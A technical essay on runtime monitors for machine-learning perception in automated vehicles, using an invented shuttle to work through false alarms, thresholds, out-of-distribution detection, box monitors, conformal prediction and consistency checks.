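Researchers disagree about whether false alarms are a safety problem. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats phantom detections as a comfort issue, not a safety-critical one, but Borg and colleagues rate needless emergency braking as a hazard that can kill. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a verifiable monitoring architecture, calls emergency braking on an empty highway "clearly unacceptable".

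Much of the disagreement arises from different assumptions about who is near the vehicle. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, by Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), considers a vehicle on a one-way road with stationary obstacles and no following traffic, where false alarms can make it useless but never unsafe. *MTBF Model for AVs*, by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), links perception errors to collision rates and includes following traffic. In its model, a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h can cause a severe rear-end collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away. The shuttle is slower, but a cyclist may be close behind it and passengers may be standing inside, so its false-alarm limit is partly a safety requirement.

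Developers can derive the false-alarm limit by adding a term to the formula, the number of needless stops per kilometre multiplied by the chance that one injures someone. Suppose one needless stop in 100,000 hurts a passenger or a cyclist, and the developers allow such injuries to use up a tenth of the target. The shuttle may then make one needless stop per 1,000 km, or one every 40 hours of driving. The required detection rate rises slightly, to 99.6%, because missed errors may now use only nine tenths of the target. The sum treats an injury from a needless stop as equal to contact with a pedestrian, so some developers may prefer a separate target for each.

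False alarms can also do harm indirectly, by making people stop using the monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) recounts a study of Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. One pilot said that a single needless manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. A shuttle attendant with an override switch might also turn off the monitor after a false alarm.

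### Choosing the alarm threshold

Many monitors calculate a risk score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous errors but also causes more unnecessary shuttle stops. The next table uses invented detection rates and numbers of stops to show how the threshold affects harm per 10 million km. The target is 1.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Needless stops per 1,000 km | Contacts from unhandled errors | Injuries from needless stops | Total harm |
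|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 20 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 99.6% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| High | 97% | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 3.5 |

The low threshold misses the target because its needless stops cause more injuries than its extra detections prevent. Developers who look only at the detection rate would still choose it, because it has the best rate.

There may be no threshold that meets both limits. *Certified Control* argues that a conventional monitor with simplified perception cannot be verifiable, sensitive to danger and tolerant of safe behaviour at once. If so, developers need a better monitor or a second source of information. *Safe Perception* (2022), for example, proposes extra filters for ambiguous detections and aims for a miss rate below 0.2% and a false-positive rate below 2%.

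Requiring several alarms in a row is another way to make this trade. Pan and colleagues' monitor usually brakes only after alarms in two or three consecutive laser scans. It braked in only 1.12% of simulated pedestrian crossings that posed no danger of a collision, but gave no brake command in 24.2% of those where prompt braking could have prevented one. Pan and colleagues accept these misses because the monitor is a last resort, and they expect the main driving system to deal first with any crossing it can see in time. That argument would not work for the shuttle's monitor, because its job is to catch the main system's failures.

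Even the remaining 75.8% is generous as a detection rate because it counts brake commands, not prevented collisions. In the crossings, the commands came on average 0.35 s before the collision would have happened. The simulated brakes took 0.2 s to respond and more time to build up force, so many of those commands probably came too late to prevent contact.

### Averages that hide a weak failure mode

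Pan and colleagues also tested the monitor behind a braking vehicle, where it gave a command in 99.95% of avoidable collisions. Pooling both sets of simulations would give a rate of 95.2%, which doesn't apply to either situation and depends mainly on how many of each the testers ran.

The same thing can happen on the shuttle. Suppose 98% of its dangerous errors are of kinds that the monitor detects 99.9% of the time. The other 2% involve people stepping out from behind parked vans, and the monitor catches only 80% of those. The average is 99.5%, which meets the original requirement. If the business park then allows more roadside parking and these cases rise to 10% of dangerous errors, the average drops to 97.9% and the accident rate rises to about 2.6 times the target.

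A safety case should therefore state a minimum detection rate for each kind of dangerous error, as well as an overall minimum. The minimum can be lower for a rare kind that seldom causes harm, provided the overall rate still meets the target.

### Per image or per encounter

The accident-rate formula uses a detection rate per dangerous error, usually per encounter with a person. Test results for detectors and monitors are often per image, and converting them to a rate per dangerous error requires an assumption about how errors cluster.

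Suppose the monitor must detect 99.5% of people, gets three images of each person before its deadline, and needs only one alarm to trigger braking. If misses in different images are independent, it needs to detect the person in 83% of images. If it detects each person in either all three images or none, it needs a per-image detection rate of 99.5%. If braking requires three alarms in a row, the per-image rate must be 99.8%, even if misses are independent.

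Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend assuming the worst about how misses are related, because successive images of the same scene are not independent. In their example, the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km and the vehicle meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, so it may miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. They require the chance of a miss to be below 0.1% in a single image taken before the last safe braking point, and do not rely on the other images to detect the obstacle. This is strict, but it means developers do not have to prove anything about how misses cluster.

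Per-image rates also don't show how long errors last. Oboril and colleagues note that, over 1,000 images, one miss lasting 500 images gives the same rate as 100 misses lasting five images each. They ran a research detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 images in total. Counting every image as a new situation, they estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give about one every 2.3 hours.

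False alarms cluster too. Requiring three alarms in a row before the shuttle stops practically eliminates needless stops if its 36 false alarms an hour are independent. But if they come from nine posters that each trigger false alarms on four consecutive images, the shuttle still stops needlessly nine times an hour.

The requirement is clearer if it is written per encounter from the start. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, give the example of a system that identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. They add that the significance of that second depends on the vehicle's speed. At 25 km/h, the vehicle travels 7 m in that time.

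### Where risk targets come from

The shuttle's target of one contact per 10 million km is invented, but a real safety case has to justify its figure. According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448 names four accepted rationales. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the data that each one draws on:

- **GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", uses the acceptance criteria of comparable established systems.
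- **Positive risk balance** requires an analysis showing how far the new system reduces risk.
- **ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an assessment of whether further reductions are feasible.
- **Minimal endogenous mortality** compares the added risk with people's natural risk of death, using statistics from the market where the system will operate.

ISO 21448 does not set a numerical target. Putze and colleagues note that German rules for autonomous vehicles accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment, even though the standard's binding clauses allow developers to assess every risk qualitatively. Civil aviation, by contrast, requires that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

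For road vehicles, the usual benchmark is human driving. Oboril and colleagues start from German motorways in 2019, where there were 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one such accident per 130,000 hours. They suggest that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better, and therefore aim for one per 1 million to 10 million hours.

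The motorway figure works out at one severe accident per 12.7 million km. It isn't directly comparable with the shuttle's target, although the two look close, because motorways have hardly any pedestrians and the figure excludes minor injuries, whereas the target covers every contact. Human-driven shuttles on similar sites would be a fairer benchmark, if their operators record minor contacts.

Published work often does not link the monitor's requirements to the accident target. Borg and colleagues allow their detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and to produce false positives in 0.1% of images, limits they adapted from earlier research and checked in simulation. Pan and colleagues justify their monitor's miss rate by its role as a last resort, without deriving it from an accident rate. Such limits may suit a demonstrator or a backup brake, but meeting them does not show that a monitor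 is good enough for a vehicle whose safety depends on it.

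## Monitors that check operating conditions and inputs

Some monitors check only the conditions around the vehicle or the image going into the detector, not what the ML component does. They raise an alarm if the conditions or image are unusual. The shuttle's light sensor and image check work this way. Neither can show whether the detector has made an error. An alarm means only that the detector is more likely to fail than usual, so a safety case has to show how strongly unusual conditions correlate with dangerous errors.

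### Rules on operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD). Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stands in for an air taxi and uses a neural network to find people on a landing pad. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but the network needs a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of at most 10 m/s, a camera tilt of at most 10 degrees and a position inside a virtual fence. People fill fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, tilt changes how people look from above, and the fence keeps trees, cars and houses out of the picture.

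Developers write down the limits, choose a sensor for each, and program the monitor to compare every reading with its limit. Some readings need a calculation first. The drone's satellite receiver gives altitude relative to a model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the height of the terrain, which it looks up in a map.

Engineers can verify such a monitor like ordinary software, because every rule has a specification and they can test both sides of every limit. But these tests don't show that the limits are right. Torens and colleagues set theirs from the available training data and engineering judgement. Developers who rely on such a monitor assume that the detector works well enough everywhere inside the limits, and that the sensors measure whatever makes it fail outside them. To support these assumptions, they need the detector's error rates close to each limit and for combinations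 of limits. For example, at 10 m/s, an image taken from 20 m will blur more than one taken from 50 m. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on another.

Their flight tests give some evidence that the limits separate easier conditions from harder ones. They made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins and several deliberately outside the limits, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. The network correctly located 51% of the mannequins overall and 87% of those in images taken inside the ODD. The tests don't show that 50 m is the right maximum height, because the drone flew at 40 m and 80 m but not in between. The network also failed on 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, where a rule monitor raises no alarm.

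A rule also fails when nobody measures the condition that matters. Dario and colleagues' ODD for runway detection requires clear daylight and no fog. Their data contained no weather or lighting measurements, so their monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude and would accept a runway in thick fog. The shuttle's light sensor has a similar weakness if it is on the roof, where it can be in full sun while a person stands in the deep shade of a loading bay.

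One response is to define the limits closer to what the component receives. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the ODD in terms of data, so a monitor can check the input image.

### Simple image properties

Torens and colleagues also built a monitor that reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. They chose the properties that these numbers measure after interviewing experts on machine perception.

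| Property | Calculation | What an extreme value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean greyscale value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i | Low contrast |
| Edge content | Share of pixels that reach 25 or more after an edge filter | Blur |

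The developers calculate these numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to each property. They then exclude the extremes of each distribution, where there were too few training images to trust the network. In operation, the monitor can reject an image if any property falls outside its range, or it can combine all four properties into a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average while allowing for properties that vary together.

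The cut-off largely determines the number of false alarms. Suppose the shuttle's developers cut off the most extreme 1% for each property. If the properties vary independently, the monitor rejects about 3.9% of images that are like the training data, or about 1,400 an hour. The shuttle's limit is one needless stop in 40 hours. Requiring several rejections in a row helps little, because an unusually bright stretch of road affects every image taken there. Developers could move the cut-off much further out, but then hardly any training images lie beyond it, so its position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A monitor like this is easier to justify if an alarm only slows the shuttle down.

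The monitor detects dangerous errors only if their causes also shift one of the four properties. Developers can test this by reproducing each cause on their list and comparing the properties with and without it. Torens and colleagues simulated a blurred lens by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but edge content never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 in the comparison flights. These results give good reason to use edge content to detect this kind of blur, and suggest that the monitor would have missed the fault without it.

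Other kinds of blur are harder to detect. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties to monitor runway images, and their monitor missed most of the model's errors under moderate frosted-glass blur. Under even mild noise, it rejected nearly every image, including many that the model handled correctly. Failures that involve only a small part of the image are harder still to detect. For example, a person in dark clothes in front of a dark doorway barely changes an average over the whole image.

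### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on the detector's training images until the copies closely match the originals. In operation, the monitor calculates the mean squared difference between the pixels of each new image and its copy, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), reports that Borg and colleagues' emergency-braking system calculates its anomaly score this way.

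This monitor works only if the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images worse than familiar ones and the detector tends to fail on the images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Developers can check both assumptions at once by collecting images on which the detector fails, including ordinary-looking ones, and comparing their reconstruction errors with those of images it gets right. Showing that the autoencoder flags images from an unrelated dataset supports only the first assumption.

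Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, although adding a distance measured on the autoencoder's compressed representation can improve accuracy. Such inputs matter a great deal for the shuttle because a pedestrian in a heavy winter coat looks much like one in an autumn coat, and the autoencoder may reconstruct both well even if the detector finds only one.

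The autoencoder can also react to features that are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there. On the shuttle, reflections on a wet road might raise the reconstruction error far more than an unusually dressed person would, because the reflections cover more pixels.

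An autoencoder is itself a neural network, and Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your Distance* that its lack of transparency makes dependability hard to guarantee. It also has to finish within the shuttle's time budget, even in the worst case. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that give running times, and even fewer that consider worst-case times.

### Statistical distance over a window

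A single image may not be enough to show that conditions have changed. SafeML, a method that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. Farhad and colleagues describe the procedure as having two phases.

Before release, developers take each feature of the training data (brightness, say) and store its empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of training examples at or below each value. They do this separately for each class. In operation, the monitor fills a buffer with new inputs, sorts them by the class that the model has assigned, and calculates the same function for the buffer. It then measures how far apart the two functions are. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between them:

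D = max | F_training(x) − F_buffer(x) |, taken over all values x.

If D is below a threshold, the system relies on the model. If D is slightly above the threshold, the monitor can collect more inputs. If D is far above it, the system takes another action, such as calling an operator.

The original method left both the buffer size and the threshold to the user. Farhad and colleagues choose the buffer size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a given difference with a given probability. They base the initial threshold on the distance between the training data and the test examples that the model got wrong. *Q-SafeML* (2025) reports that tuning the threshold is still a challenge, but the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML as a technique for quantifying uncertainty.

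SafeML assumes that the model becomes less accurate as the distance grows, and some evidence supports this. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) reports that the original experiments, on tabular data, found a correlation between distance and performance. In Farhad and colleagues' driving simulation, misclassified points lay further from the training data than correctly classified ones. Their traffic-sign experiment is weaker evidence. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they treated one kind of sign as outside its scope, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. If the network did as well as before on the other signs, about nine in ten of its errors were then on the excluded kind. Such an experiment can show that SafeML detects a new kind of sign, but it reveals little about errors on familiar ones.

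The buffer also takes time to fill. Suppose the shuttle's monitor compares brightness over the last 100 images, which is ten seconds of driving, and raises an alarm when D exceeds 0.3. If the shuttle enters a fog bank where every image is brighter than anything in the training data, each new image adds about 0.01 to D, so the alarm comes after roughly three seconds. By then the shuttle has travelled more than 21 m, which is longer than its 13.5 m braking zone. If the detector misses a person in three images, those images can change D by at most 0.03, so the monitor won't react to the error.

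A shorter buffer reacts faster but is less reliable. With ten images, D exceeds about 0.4 by chance one time in twenty, even if the images are independent. In practice, ten consecutive images show almost the same scene, and one scene nearly always differs from a training set collected along the whole route. SafeML therefore seems a poor choice for catching single dangerous errors on the shuttle. It is better suited to lasting changes, such as dusk or a slowly clouding lens, and to the fleet operator's monthly reviews.

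### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Checks on image properties, reconstruction error and statistical distance all measure how unfamiliar an input is. They can achieve a high detection rate only if the model makes most of its errors on unfamiliar inputs.

That can be false even when unfamiliar inputs are far more dangerous than familiar ones. Suppose the shuttle meets 10,000 people, and 1% of these encounters are unfamiliar. The detector makes a dangerous error in 20% of the unfamiliar encounters and 0.2% of the familiar ones.

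| Encounters | Number | Dangerous errors | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | about 20 | about 9,880 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject all 100 unfamiliar encounters and nothing else. Of those 100 alarms, 80 would be false. The detector would catch half of the dangerous errors, far below the 99.6% detection rate the shuttle needs, even though an unfamiliar encounter is a hundred times as risky as a familiar one.

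Guérin and colleagues tested the assumption in 2022 with image classifiers. They paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three showing new kinds of object, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of adversarial images. With two network designs, that gave 54 combinations. A simulated detector that perfectly identified unfamiliar images missed the classifiers' errors on familiar images and rejected many altered and adversarial images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. It raised no false alarms on new kinds of object, but only because the classifiers had no correct label for those objects.

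They then compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations, scoring each monitor once on finding unfamiliar inputs and once on finding errors. The Outside-the-Box monitor was clearly the most cautious in the scores for finding errors, but this was not apparent from the scores for finding unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chooses a monitor from a published ranking of out-of-distribution detectors may therefore choose the wrong one.

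These experiments used small images and no vehicle, so the percentages don't apply to the shuttle. They probably also overstate how well the monitors work, for two reasons. The researchers set most thresholds at the best value for each test, which nobody can know in advance. Their tests also contained a large share of unfamiliar images. A vehicle on a fixed route meets mostly familiar ones, so errors on familiar images count for more.

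Later work has mostly built on this result. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, however familiar the input is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) adds another reason for caution. An image may look valid and produce a confident output without activating the internal features the model relies on, and no check on the image alone would reveal this. Hodge and colleagues found that some authors still judge how safely a monitor will work by how accurately it recognises out-of-distribution inputs.

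### Why no detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input

Recognising unfamiliar inputs has no general solution. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied algorithms that learn only from familiar examples and must later separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if an algorithm's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as it receives more examples, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that the task isn't learnable without restrictions on the inputs.

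The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose the training data include a few people in yellow rain capes on the shuttle's route. Rejecting such images may be best if the site later installs yellow bollards that look the same from a distance, but accepting them is best if it never does. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has to learn the same rule, which is wrong in one of them. More images of the capes don't help, because the missing information is about the bollards.

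Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity, even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that removing the limit on complexity doesn't solve this. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs could still run in infinitely many places between and around the familiar examples, however many the algorithm has.

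The task becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The monitor can then accept any input whose distance from a training example is less than the gap, because no unfamiliar input can be that close. With enough training examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results if one of the two distributions is smooth enough.

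A safety case needs to establish how many examples are enough. A gap alone doesn't let developers calculate this number in advance, because the number depends on the distribution of familiar inputs, which they don't know. They also need to limit how widely the familiar inputs spread.

Out-of-distribution detection can still be useful. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, points out that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. The 2022 paper finds that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. A lens covered in mud probably meets that description, but winter coats don't, because clothing changes gradually from autumn to winter. The paper concludes that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm"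 and recommends different algorithms for different situations. A claim that the shuttle's monitor detects "unfamiliar inputs" is therefore too broad to support, but the developers can test a claim that it detects mud on the lens.

### Cautions for safety engineers

Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is sensible, but the requirement must also state which events count. For the shuttle, the true-positive rate should be the share of dangerous errors that the monitor flags in time, measured separately for each cause assigned to the monitor. This share may be much lower than the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor recognises.

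They also point out that an out-of-distribution input isn't necessarily unsafe, but that the safety case offers guarantees only within an assumed operating domain. This is a good reason to keep ODD monitors even if they catch few errors. The shuttle should stop after dark, because nobody has shown that its detector works then.

The choice of test data can make a monitor look better than it is. Hodge and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on which out-of-distribution samples the testers pick, and that inputs close to the training data remain hard to recognise, for example when two objects differ in meaning but share a similar shape and texture. If a monitor is based on a foundation model, a large network trained on vast collections of data, the supposedly unfamiliar test images may already have been in the model's training data, so the test wouldn't show how it handles new ones.

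Errors in the monitor's own training data also matter. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection algorithms in which wrong labels clearly reduced performance. Many of the algorithms could not separate familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar images. Even with correct labels, a monitor may learn to treat the model's own failures as normal. Removing the images that the model misclassified before fitting the monitor takes almost no extra work and can help slightly. When Guérin and colleagues did this for one monitor, its average share of detected errors rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were correct barely changed.

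Hodge and colleagues report that when training data cover part of the ODD poorly, safety engineers currently refine the requirements or reduce the ODD. This may work better than improving the monitor. For example, if low morning sun causes most of the unusual glare on the shuttle's route, the operator could start the service an hour later. The operator can enforce that rule with a clock, which is much easier to verify than a monitor that has to recognise glare.

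## Monitors that check the model's internal state and outputs

Some monitors examine the detector itself, using either the numbers inside the network or the boxes and scores it outputs. Unlike a light sensor or an image check, which reacts the same way whatever the detector does with the image, these monitors may catch errors on ordinary-looking images, but they still have to infer the errors from indirect signs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways to do this: comparing the output with another sensor, applying domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing outputs over time, and monitoring how the network reaches its decision. The first three also work for conventional software, while the last is specific to neural networks.

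### Box monitors

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, or feature values. A box monitor stores the ranges that these values normally take and raises an alarm when a new image falls outside them. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build one as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the feature values at a layer near the output. Keep only the images that the network classified correctly.
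2. For each class, group similar records into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every feature. These limits form a feature box, which has nothing to do with the bounding boxes that the shuttle's detector draws round people.
4. In operation, check whether the new image's values lie inside any feature box for the class that the network has predicted. If they don't, raise an alarm.

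*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two features. In it, the network correctly classified four training examples of one class, and they fall into two clusters.

| Feature box | Training examples | Range of feature 1 | Range of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.078, 0.062) and (0.222, 0.162) | 0.078 to 0.222 | 0.062 to 0.162 |
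| B | (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71) | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.71 |

A new input with the values (0.14, 0.13) lies in box A, so the monitor accepts it. An input with the values (0.58, 0.56) lies in neither box and triggers an alarm. Without clustering, a single box round all four examples would contain that second input, along with (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), two training examples that the network had wrongly assigned to this class. Wu and colleagues draw extra boxes round such known errors. If a new input lies in both a box of correct predictions and a box of wrong ones, their monitor reports uncertainty.

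The method relies on feature values near the output being similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. A safety case needs the stronger assumption that when the detector makes a dangerous error, the feature values fall outside the boxes.

Most of the evidence comes from tests on kinds of image that the network was not trained on. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and tested them on all the classes. Thresholds on the network's confidence did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. Box monitors did better and took less than a millisecond per image. Wu and colleagues tested monitors for a handwritten-digit network on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised very few false alarms but missed a great many of the inputs they should have rejected. Smaller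 boxes caught more of these inputs, but a box that shrinks to a single training example is useless.

A successor to this method, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score that counts how many feature values, over several layers, lie outside the best-fitting box. Developers can then choose an alarm threshold. With a network trained on ten classes, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one about 94% of the time if it came from a very different collection, and 91% of the time if it came from a similar one. With 100 classes, the figures were 88% and 77%. Adding earlier layers improved results for the very different images but did little for the similar ones, and with 100 classes it made results for the similar ones worse. This is discouraging for the shuttle,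 whose detector is more likely to encounter an unusual pedestrian than an image very different from its training data.

The monitor misses an error when the resulting feature values fall inside a box. One reason this happens is that a box treats each feature separately. The two features rise together in box B's training examples, yet the monitor would accept (0.69, 0.71), which is unlike either example. Henzinger and colleagues tried a tighter shape that takes pairs of features into account. It took 121 seconds on a test that boxes finished in 2 seconds, and boxes on four layers still gave better results.

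A more basic problem for the shuttle is that when the detector misses a person, it predicts no class, so step 4 has no feature boxes to look up. A box monitor could flag a wrong "vehicle" label or a phantom detection, but those are the less dangerous errors on the list. Developers could treat "nobody here" as a class, but its boxes would have to cover every empty stretch of road and would probably be too large to exclude much. Dario and colleagues note that most monitors of this family are designed for image classifiers and that very few exist for object detectors.

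### Confidence scores and ensembles

A simpler monitor checks the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score x, and a function called softmax converts these scores into percentages:

p(i) = e^x(i) / Σ e^x(j), with the sum taken over all classes.

If the shuttle's detector scores an object 4 for "person" and 1 for "vehicle", those scores convert to 95% and 5%. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest percentage is below a threshold such as 90%.

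A monitor that relies on the network's confidence works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Training doesn't ensure this, and because the confidence scores for the known classes must add up to 100%, each score is only relative to the other known classes. Cheng and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested one on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, it gave a single digit a score of at least 95%.

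Dividing the raw scores by a number above 1, the temperature, makes the percentages less extreme. With a temperature of 3, the shuttle's 95% becomes 73%. Cheng and colleagues found that this temperature, with a threshold of 60%, filtered out much of the clothing while keeping the network's performance on digits. It would not help the shuttle, because with only two labels, changing the temperature has the same effect as moving the threshold.

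Developers want confidence scores to be calibrated, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is hard to guarantee for driving because nobody knows the distribution of real-world driving data.

An ensemble monitor measures uncertainty by comparing several networks trained from different random starting points. It runs them all on each image and raises an alarm when they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that requires training only one network, which it runs several times with different neurons switched off. Unlike a threshold on a single detector's confidence, an ensemble can reveal a missed pedestrian if at least one network detects the person.

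This method relies on the networks making different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images may well make the same ones. If the training data contain nobody carrying a large umbrella, all five networks may miss such a person, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Five networks also need about five times as much computation as one, which uses up the shuttle's time budget unless they run in parallel.

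### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a monitor's alarm threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share ε of dangerous errors. The shuttle's required detection rate of 99.6% corresponds to ε = 0.004. The developers then proceed as follows:

1. Collect T dangerous errors and calculate the monitor's risk score for each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
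3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(T + 1) rounded down.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold.

With 999 errors, k is 4. The score of the next dangerous error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 4 in 1,000 chance of falling below the threshold.

"Equally likely" is true only if the T old errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If they are, the monitor misses the next error with a probability of at most ε. This probability is an average over the sets of T errors that the developers might have collected and the errors that might come next.

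*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), which applies the method to warning systems, notes that the guarantee holds whatever score the developers use, and that a better score reduces false alarms. Even a monitor that gave every image a random score could satisfy the guarantee, by raising an alarm on about 99.6% of all images.

Collecting too few dangerous errors also leads to false alarms. The paper proves that a warning system whose guarantee depends only on the ranking of scores must raise false alarms at a rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε, where T is the number of dangerous errors collected. With T = 100 and ε = 0.004, the system must raise false alarms in at least about 60% of safe cases. The bound does not reach zero until T = 249.

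Exchangeability is easily violated. Developers should count encounters rather than images, because a hundred images of the same missed person are not a hundred exchangeable errors. Errors may also differ between the simulator and the road, or between summer and winter. After retraining the detector, developers have to collect new errors and set the threshold again.

Even with exchangeable data, an individual monitor can miss a larger share of errors than the average. Suppose the developers collect 249 errors and set the threshold at the lowest score. Monitors calibrated this way would miss 0.4% of errors on average, but each has a 37% chance of missing more. To be 95% confident that their monitor misses no more than 0.4%, the developers would need about 750 errors, all with scores at or above the threshold.

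The average also covers all kinds of error. Suppose one dangerous error in 500 involves a person in a wheelchair. A monitor that misses every one of these errors, and 0.2% of all others, has an overall miss rate of 0.4%, which still satisfies the guarantee. The developers could set a separate threshold for each kind of error, but they would need at least 249 examples of each, or 2,490 for the ten kinds on the shuttle's list. Any kind missing from the list would still have no guarantee of its own.

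### Consistency over time

A consistency check looks for impossible changes in the detector's output, such as a person vanishing between two images taken a tenth of a second apart or turning into a vehicle. It uses only the output, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Chen and colleagues describe two versions.

The first monitor compares the movements of detected objects with those in the training data. The developers divide the image into regions and record how objects of each class moved between regions in the labelled training sequences and how large they were. In the paper's example, cars that moved from region 3 to region 6 had sizes of 2.7 to 2.8 in the first image and 2.9 to 3 in the second. If the detector reports a car making the same move with a size of 3.2 in the second image, the monitor reports an abnormal size. It reports an abnormal loss if an object disappears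 from a region where no labelled object of its class has disappeared.

The second version checks whether an object's class changes. Ordinary tracking software matches objects only with others of the same class, so if a car is relabelled as a van, the software treats it as one object leaving and another arriving. The monitor ignores class labels while it matches objects by position, then compares the labels. If it matches a truck with the van next to it, it raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues reduce such mistakes by letting each object match several nearby ones and raising an alarm only if none of them has the same class.

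They tested both versions with a standard detector on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and report an 84% success rate in filtering out problematic predictions. Both versions processed about 20 images a second, which is fast enough for the shuttle's camera, which takes ten. The 84% covers problematic predictions in general, so it can't serve as a detection rate for dangerous errors.

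A consistency check works for flickering detections, but only if the detector was right at some point. If the detector never finds a person, there is no earlier box to compare with, so the output is consistent even though it is wrong.

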